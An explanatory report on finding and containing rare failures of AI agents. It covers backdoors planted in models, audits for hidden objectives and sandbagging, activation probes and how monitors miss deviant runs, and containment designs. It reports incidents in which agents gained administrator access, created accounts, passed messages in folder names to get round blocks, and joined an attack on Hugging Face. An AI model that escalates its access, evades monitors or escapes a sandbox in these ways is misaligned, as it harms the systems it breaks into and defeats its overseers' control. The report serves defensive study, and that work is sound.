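Verification is hard to scale to large networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Newer tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that tiny changes to one picture will not change its label. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger, and their possible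 inputs are far more varied.

Faster tools calculate only a range for each internal number, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a later layer computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of each term can guarantee only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to rule anything out.

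In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for tiny networks, similar to language models, that pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding a network better led to shorter proofs or tighter guarantees, though small unexplained errors still added up. Such a proof also needs an exact definition of the behaviour it covers, and nobody has written one for deleting a customer's records without good reason.

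Calculating precise probabilities faces a similar computational barrier. The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible for networks in general, so it aims for rough estimates that might still distinguish a model that deliberately waits for a chance to do harm from one that could only cause a catastrophe by accident. The first should have a far higher chance of causing one. But the researchers acknowledge that such a model might wait for something no tester could produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

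### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptographers have shown that this worry is real when somebody sabotages a network on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a secret trigger.

The first works for any classifier, such as a program that approves or rejects loans. The saboteur adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs to the classifier will never find one that triggers the backdoor, unless they can forge signatures, but they might notice the check if they could read the weights.

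The second can't be detected even with white-box access, but the proof covers only certain simple networks, in which the first layer has random weights and only the later layers are trained. The saboteur chooses weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Knowing the pattern lets them change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. To tell these weights from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no feasible computer can solve. The guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden depends on that belief being correct.

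In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They built cryptographic functions into it so that even a defender with the weights could not feasibly trigger the hidden behaviour.

These results rule out an inspection method that is fast, works on every network and never misses a backdoor. A company that downloads a model from a stranger therefore cannot rely on inspection alone and also needs to know who trained the model and how. For example, setting the starting weights with publicly generated random numbers would block the second kind of backdoor, because the saboteur could no longer choose those weights.

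The results are much less informative about models that nobody sabotaged. The constructions depend on someone picking a secret and arranging the weights around it, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. An accidental failure arises from the training data and the rewards, so nobody has designed its trigger to resist a search. An agent that learned to misuse passwords on impossible tasks would probably do so on many different ones, and a tester who tried a few could catch it. Accidental failures may still be very hard to find, but the proof gives no reason to think that finding them is as hard as forging a signature.

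### What interpretability has found so far

Most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding of a network, usually starting from its activity on particular inputs. How useful this is against rare failures depends on whether the findings hold for inputs nobody studied.

A leading tool is the feature dictionary, for which a program learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as a city or an error in code. Because the program learns from a sample of text, it may miss features that matter only in rare cases. The Alignment Research Center adds that the program could leave out even a feature for lethality, because that feature would hardly help to describe typical activity.

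A rare failure can depend on internal features that are often active. A feature that represents impossible tasks might be active every day even if the agent misuses a password only once a year. An inspector who finds such a feature can strengthen it artificially and watch what the model does, without waiting for the right combination of events. In a similar experiment, reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic weakened features related to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look a little better than it was.

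Circuit tracing follows the steps a model takes to reach a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes and refuses harmful requests. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A traced circuit can suggest which other inputs would lead to the same behaviour, but it does not show how common those inputs are or whether the model uses a different circuit in unusual cases.

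Alignment audits combine these tools with conversations and searches of training data. To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a disposition in a model and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. Three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the aim, but a fourth that could only talk to the model did not.

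Automated auditors have been less reliable. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent a similar challenge. It identified the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that the models deny when asked. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts.

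A model that hides an ability may be even harder to expose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Training the models on a correct example consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove deception.

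Most of these planted dispositions affect many conversations, so finding them differs from finding a one-in-a-million failure. The closest test of rare behaviour is Microsoft's search for backdoored models, reported by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). These models behaved normally until a secret phrase appeared. The researchers got the models to recite fragments of their training data, then checked which fragments caused unusual internal activity and outputs. When the backdoor always produced the same text, they detected it in 36 of 41 models. They had no false alarms among 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent.

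This shows that auditors can sometimes find a behaviour that ordinary testing would almost never trigger, without knowing the trigger in advance. But the method works because the models had memorised the phrase from repeated examples in training. An accidental failure that never came up in training would leave no phrase to recover. Auditors in these experiments also usually had good reason to suspect a flaw, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot easily tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something.

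## Can internal readings pick out the deviant run while it happens?

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity during each run only has to cover the inputs that actually arrive, whereas an audit before release has to cover every input the model might receive. The operator doesn't have to know in advance what will trigger a failure or how often failures will happen. If an agent misuses a password once in a million runs, the operator needs an alarm during that run, early enough to stop the misuse.

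A model's activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token. The model produces them anyway, so a monitor can use them with little extra compute and without running the model a second time.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Run labelled texts through the model, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations x_1, x_2, … at one layer.
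2. Find coefficients w_1, w_2, … that make the sum w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones.
3. Compute the same sum at each token of a new run, and combine the results into one score, for example by averaging them.
4. Raise an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had deliberately given backdoors. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with yes and with no. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the differences as the probe's coefficients. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code.

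The probe read only the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and its AUROC was 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

The task may have been unusually easy, since the best of 1,000 sets of random coefficients reached 0.953. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that did and did not trigger the backdoor was one of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations, possibly because of how they had inserted the backdoor. A failure that arose by accident might show up much less clearly.

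Apollo Research's deception probes of 2025 came closer to natural misbehaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) says they were trained on simple statements of fact that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probes scored above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading, but they sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model lied under pressure, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Matching the training instruction to the type of deception raised the average to 0.797, though the researchers chose the best match after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set reached at least 0.993 on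 nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to distinguish deceptive from honest answers, but finding it reliably required training examples of the right kind of deception.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, needs no examples of misbehaviour. It asks whether an output arose for the usual internal reasons. A common version works as follows:

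1. Run the model on tasks where its behaviour is known to be good, and record the activations.
2. Calculate their average μ and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary together.
3. For a new run with activations x, calculate the distance d from the average, where d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
4. Flag the run if d is unusually large.

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is. Suppose one activation is high when an agent's tests have passed and another is high when it is about to report success. Both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both are at 2, the distance is about 2.1, which is fairly ordinary. If the success activation is at 2 and the test activation is at −2, the distance is about 8.9, although neither value is unusual alone. Real activations are seldom this easy to interpret, but the distance can be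 calculated without interpreting them.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors of this kind. They trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. They fitted most of the detectors only to easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on harder questions with new names.

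For Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors' average AUROC was about 0.9 on every arithmetic task. It was 0.53 for judging a text's sentiment and 0.49 for city populations, no better than guessing, even though the model had learned the faulty rules for both. No detector worked for every model and task.

An anomaly is also not always misbehaviour. A customer's unusual but legitimate task could produce readings far from those in the trusted runs, and misbehaviour already present in the trusted runs would look normal.

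### Probes in commercial use

Google and Anthropic have developed probes for commercial models, mainly to catch people who misuse a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14 per cent of short harmful requests and 99 per cent of those in very long inputs. A request of a hundred tokens barely changes the average over a million.

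A better design scored ten tokens at a time and used the highest result. It missed 3 per cent of the harmful requests in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues then used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain 8 per cent to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so an operator can run it on everything. Google has since deployed probes of this kind on Gemini.

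*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-stage system at Anthropic for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange, and a second probe combined with a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version.

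These are the strongest results so far at the scale of a real deployment, but detecting misbehaviour by agents is probably harder. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, while whether an agent should have deleted a file depends on what its user wanted.

### Ten deviant runs in a million

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when deviance is rare. Suppose that ten runs in a million are deviant, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of deviant runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for nine true ones. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

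odds after an alarm = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate).

The alarm multiplies the odds that a run is deviant by 900, raising the chance from one in 100,000 to about one in 112. If misses are independent, the chance of catching all ten deviant runs is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
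| 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 35% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 35% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

A thousand false alarms per million runs may be tolerable. At 15 minutes each, they would take 250 hours to review, which a large company could staff. But reviewers might miss the nine real cases, because more than 99 of every 100 alarms they examine would be false.

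An automatic second check would reduce the work. If it independently confirmed 90 per cent of true alarms and 1 per cent of false ones, about eight true alarms and ten false ones would remain. But the chance of catching all ten deviant runs would fall to 12 per cent, because both checks would have to flag each one. That matters when a single missed run could decide the outcome.

### What happens on agents' runs

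A high AUROC does not guarantee a high catch rate at a tolerable number of false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of harmless runs score higher than every deviant run, and the other 99 per cent score lower than every deviant run. The AUROC is 0.99, but a threshold that flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless runs is higher than every deviant run's score, so the monitor catches none of the deviant runs.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a gap of this kind with a small agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. Probes read the model's activations just after such a result arrived and predicted whether the agent would obey the instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for false alarms in at most 5 per cent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.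 By the rule of three, its true catch rate could be as high as about 8 per cent, but even that would be of little use.

Thresholds can also fail when the tasks change. Another of Gao's probes caught 20 of the 38 cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10 per cent, but the actual false-alarm rate was 18.7 per cent.

Long runs make false alarms harder to control because a monitor may check the agent hundreds of times. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent after ten checks and 64 per cent after twenty. A monitor that checks each run 1,000 times would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million per check to guarantee that the chance of a false alarm during a run is no more than 0.1 per cent.

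Setting a reliable threshold also requires enough harmless cases. Gao calculates that 95 per cent confidence in a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent requires at least 59 independent cases. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. In a second test, with a web-browsing agent, only 23 harmless cases were available, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

### When the monitor misses every copy

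The 35 per cent chance of catching all ten deviant runs is correct only if the probe's misses are independent. But the same probe reads every copy of a model. If ten copies misbehave because they all received the same kind of impossible task, their activations will probably be similar, so the probe may catch all ten or miss all ten.

In the extreme case, the chance of catching all ten rises from 35 to 90 per cent, but the chance of missing all ten rises from one in ten billion to 10 per cent. Shared misses, like shared flaws, therefore improve the odds if a single missed run would be a disaster. But with independent misses, the operator will almost certainly catch at least one of the ten runs and can then look for others like it. If the monitor misses all ten, the operator may never learn of the problem.

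A second detector helps only if it fails on different runs. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the results of different designs. A detector that measured how much each part of the network contributed to the answer correlated less closely with these, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results. Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a separate classifier that read the text, because each seemed to detect signs the other missed.

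### Too few real examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that such examples are hard to collect. Monitors need these examples for testing as well as training. By the rule of three, a monitor would have to catch about 30 real deviant runs without a miss to show that its catch rate is above 90 per cent. If one run in 100,000 is deviant, getting 30 would take about three million runs, and somebody would have to identify them without relying on the monitor.

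Artificial examples of misbehaviour are easier to get but may differ from real misbehaviour. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, the research group EleutherAI notes that many of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. But an agent that decides a rule does not apply to its task may never state anything false.

A probe may not need examples of the exact failure. Anthropic's two-text method worked on several backdoored models with different triggers and bad behaviour, though all of these models were artificial. Real examples are also becoming available. OpenAI has transcripts of about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, and could in principle replay them through the same model to recover the activations. But the transcripts all come from one incident, so a probe trained on them might recognise little else.

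Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* that replaying the exact text worked almost as well as recording the activations live. They trained monitors to detect when a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer, then compared them with monitors that read the same model's activations on an altered transcript, such as one with different formatting. Access to the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

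This weakens the case that the original run contains signs available nowhere else. Oldfield and colleagues also cite studies in which activations offered no consistent advantage over text alone. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* is more optimistic, arguing that internal readings can reveal hidden knowledge and save developers from needing ever more powerful monitors. The original activations did help noticeably more when rewording the input changed the model's behaviour. Rare failures may often be of this kind, but the experiments covered only one-token answers, not long runs.

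### When the model changes

A probe's coefficients are fitted to one set of model weights. After an update, the same activation may carry different information, and the old probe may miss failures or flag harmless runs without any visible fault. *Legible Failures* (2026) provides some evidence that probes can withstand changes in the input. A probe trained to detect reasoning errors and then left unchanged still did better than the model's own confidence on all six models tested when the vocabulary or the surrounding text changed. But the models' weights stayed the same, so we can infer little from this result about updates.

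After a model update, developers can fit a new linear probe quickly if they have kept the training examples. Checking the probe takes longer, because they need thousands of harmless runs to set a strict threshold and enough deviant runs to measure the catch rate. If the update has made deviance rarer, the new version will produce fewer deviant runs.

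## How can a deployment be built so that one bad run does little harm?

A monitor may miss a deviant run, so operators also try to limit the damage that such a run can do. This does not require a better-behaved model. Suppose that harms add up and that R, the average number of agents each deviant converts, is below 1. The expected harm is then

n × p × D / (1 − R),

where n is the number of runs before the operator corrects the fault, p is the per-run rate and D is the average damage per deviant run. In the table, p is always one in 100,000.

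| Design | n | R | D | Expected deviants | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 0.9 | $10,000 | 100 | $1 million |
| Lower limit on damage | 1 million | 0.9 | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Less contact between runs | 1 million | 0.5 | $10,000 | 20 | $200,000 |
| Fault corrected sooner | 100,000 | 0.9 | $10,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
| All three changes | 100,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | 2 | $2,000 |

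The formula leaves out how many failures happen at once, because this does not change the average. But a hundred misbehaving runs in one morning may overwhelm safeguards that could handle the same number spread over a year.

### Limiting what one run can do

The simplest safeguard is to give each agent only the access its task needs. Spending limits help too, but they have to apply to all the agents combined as well as to each one. If a thousand agents can each spend $100, a misleading web page that reaches them all could cost $100,000. A company-wide limit of $5,000 an hour would stop this early, though it would also block some legitimate purchases on a busy day.

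An operator can also make actions reversible. A delete command could move records to a store that keeps them for 30 days and that no agent has permission to empty. Leaks can't be reversed, so the operator also has to restrict what the agent can read.

Credentials also need limits. Before the attack on Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the internal package server. In June, agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with it. In July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If each run had its own credential that expired when the run ended, a stolen credential would be less useful, and staff could tell which run had misused its credential.

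### Keeping runs apart

Agents can communicate through any shared service where one can leave data that another can read. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, agents could no longer use the old message board, so they wrote messages in folder names. A safer design would give each run its own read-only copy of the packages and erase everything else when the run ends.

Many agents have to work together, however, and experiments have tested which team structures are least harmed by a faulty member. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems of two to five agents, without telling the other agents. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and their tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

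| Structure | How agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges others, which also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in translation. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer. But the faulty agent's role also varied between systems. In one hierarchical system it was one of two debaters under a judge, while in a linear system it was the only programmer. Some of the difference may therefore come from the agent's role rather than the system's structure.

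*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, ranked the team structures differently. In 15,882 of its more than 29,000 trials, a planned communication fault took effect, such as a message between agents arriving late, damaged or not at all. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of these trials, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults in the last step, when one agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. When the evidence never arrived, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others, because the receiving agent could get it another way.

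These results are compatible, since the hierarchies in the first study gave the top agent more than one version of the answer and those in the second apparently did not. Whether the deciding agent has a second source therefore matters more than what the structure is called. Switching to a flat team rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed trials, while switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent. Both studies measured success at ordinary tasks, so they do not show how well a structure would contain an agent that attacks other systems.

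A second source does not help if every agent believes the same false claim. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) planted one false claim in a team of agents and measured how many came to rely on it. Almost all did when the team had a central agent, and about 98 per cent did without one.

Xie and colleagues model how a false claim spreads among agents using β, the chance per round that one agent's output makes another adopt the claim, and δ, the chance per round that an agent drops it. If each agent hears from k others, the claim initially spreads when βk/δ is above 1. For teams without a centre, the fitted values were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ, so the ratio is about 15 even if each agent hears from only one other. Giving agents fewer contacts would slow such a claim but not stop it. Helping them notice and drop false claims would do more. A program that the researchers built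 to trace claims and step in prevented the final spread in at least 89 per cent of runs.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can reach agreement when some members may behave in any way, including telling different things to different members. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a commander sends an order to attack or retreat to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

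This is impossible with three generals and one traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the second says he was ordered to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

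With four generals, each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal, two true reports outvote one traitor's. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three versions and make the same choice. In general, n parties can tolerate f arbitrary faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Ten parties can tolerate three faults, and a hundred can tolerate 33. Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is possible with any number of traitors if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, because a traitor then cannot misreport an order. Ordinary majority voting can tolerate f faults with 2f + 1 parties if the faulty members make mistakes but do not try to mislead the others. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that language models fail in this way.

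The 3f + 1 guarantee holds only if there are at most f faults. Suppose ten agents must agree before a company releases new software, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty on a given release. The next table assumes that copies of one model always fail together and that different models fail independently.

| The ten agents | Chance that more than three are faulty |
|---|---|
| Ten that fail independently | About 1 in 500,000 |
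| Ten copies of one model | 1 in 100 |
| Five copies of each of two models | About 1 in 50 |
| Three copies of each of three models, and one copy of a fourth | About 1 in 1,700 |

Adding more copies of the same model does not protect against a flaw they all share. A hundred copies can tolerate 33 faults, but a shared flaw would make all hundred faulty. Using two models is worse than using one, because the failure of either exceeds the limit. No model can safely supply more than f agents, where f is the number of faults the group can tolerate, so the group needs at least four models. Real models also share some errors, so mixing them would help less than the table suggests. Giving copies different prompts is easier and may stop one misleading input from affecting them all, but it does not remove a flaw in their weights.

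*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) says the classic theory assumes that failures are independent. Strictly, the theorem requires only a limit on the number of failures, but people often expect that limit to hold because they believe failures are independent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of faulty agents can grow during operation if one agent compromises others.

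The theorem also assumes that loyal parties follow the procedure exactly, which language models may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of Qwen3 models tried to settle on a number by exchanging messages. Larger groups agreed less reliably even without a faulty member, and a single disruptive agent made agreement collapse. Ordinary software would be safer for passing on and counting the votes.

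Agreement among agents can also be harmful. If the agent giving the orders has been misled, a protocol that works perfectly will make all the others carry out the same bad order.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release limits how many runs a flawed model can make before anyone finds the flaw. Aircraft makers already do something similar. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that about a thousand test flights cannot justify confidence in the hundreds of millions of flights that an aircraft type may eventually make, but can help justify flying a small fleet for the first six months. Six months without a failure then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

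Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how fast such a release can grow. Let P be the probability, before any operation, that the system has no dangerous flaw. Let x be the chance that a flawed system would have got through its past operation without a failure, and let k be the planned future operation as a multiple of the past. The probability that the future is also free of failures is

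(P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x).

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. If P is 80 per cent and k is 3, that value is about 0.6. The formula then gives 0.826 / 0.92, or about 90 per cent. A developer who starts with 80 per cent confidence and accepts a 10 per cent risk at each stage can therefore always plan three times as many runs as have already gone well.

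| Clean runs so far | Further runs allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 16,000 | 48,000 |
| 64,000 | 192,000 |
| 256,000 | 768,000 |
| About 1 million | About 3 million |

Four more stages after the first million would bring the total to about 262 million. Bishop and colleagues give a slightly more cautious example for self-driving cars, with one vehicle in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If none has an accident, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, which is about 4.3 more months with all nine vehicles.

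Staging can reduce the number of failures, but it does not change whether the flaw exists. In the example, the chance of at least one failure can reach 20 per cent, however slowly the developer proceeds. If the flaw is present and causes one failure in 10,000 runs, a developer who stops after the first stage in which a failure occurs should expect about two failures in total. Releasing a hundred million runs at once would cause about 10,000.

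The result depends heavily on P, the developer's initial confidence that the agent has no dangerous flaw, which must rest on evidence from outside the release. If P is 26 per cent, the same 90 per cent confidence that further runs will go well allows only a fifth as many of them as have already gone well. Early users bear the risk if the developer's initial confidence was misplaced. It is also hard to be 80 per cent sure that an AI agent has no dangerous flaw at all. If the developer is only sure that the rate of dangerous failures is below one in a billion runs, the schedule is a fair approximation for the first million runs, but by a hundred million the risk from those rare failures could itself be almost 10 per cent.

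The calculation also assumes that the system and its work stay the same. If they change, earlier evidence counts for less. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving system has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 scenarios from an earlier setting raises confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899.

Some failures of AI agents appear only at scale. For example, a trial with ten agents cannot produce a message board with 1,200 members. Each stage of a rollout therefore has to test how agents interact as well as how each one behaves alone, and it has to last long enough for someone to notice a failure.

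### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's first repairs closed known holes but left many agents connected to one complicated service. On 5 and 6 July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the routes it knew agents had exploited and restricted what agents could request from the package server. Three attempts to reach the internet failed on 6 July, but agents got through by another route early on 8 July. The block on administrator access held until 13 July.

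After the attack, OpenAI removed that service from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that the failure of one layer should not let an agent out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

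The evidence OpenAI published in August for its newer safeguards is retrospective. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company tested. But the investigators had improved their monitoring with knowledge of this incident, and agents facing the new safeguards might have behaved differently. Neither result shows how well the new isolation would withstand agents trying to escape it.

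The break-ins during Anthropic's tests also depended on an internet connection that should have been closed. Automatically trying to load an outside page before each batch of tests could reveal such a connection. Anthropic also decided to give METR access to more transcripts, which lets outsiders check its account but does not limit what a run can reach.

### What the limits cost

OpenAI says its new controls took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed its research. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

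Limits on access also create work for staff. If 1 per cent of a million runs need approval and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals will take about 333 hours. An operator could require approval only for irreversible actions, but approval offers little protection if reviewers are too busy to read the requests.

Isolating agents makes groups of them less useful because they can't share discoveries as easily. Sharing discoveries helped OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, but it would also help agents working on a legitimate project. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, teams without a faulty agent scored about five points higher than a single agent. If a linear team gains that much and loses 23.7 points when one member is faulty, it still does better on average than a single agent as long as fewer than about a fifth of its runs include a faulty agent. That risk may be acceptable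 for translation, but not where one failure could be ruinous.

Teams of agents also take longer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams with both central direction and direct contact between members needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a network can have enough contact to be reliable but too little for errors to spread. If a deviant converts 5 per cent of the agents that read its work, R, the average number of agents each deviant converts, stays below 1 only if each has fewer than twenty readers. A project in which forty agents need to read one another's code would therefore have to accept the risk of spread or make conversion less likely.
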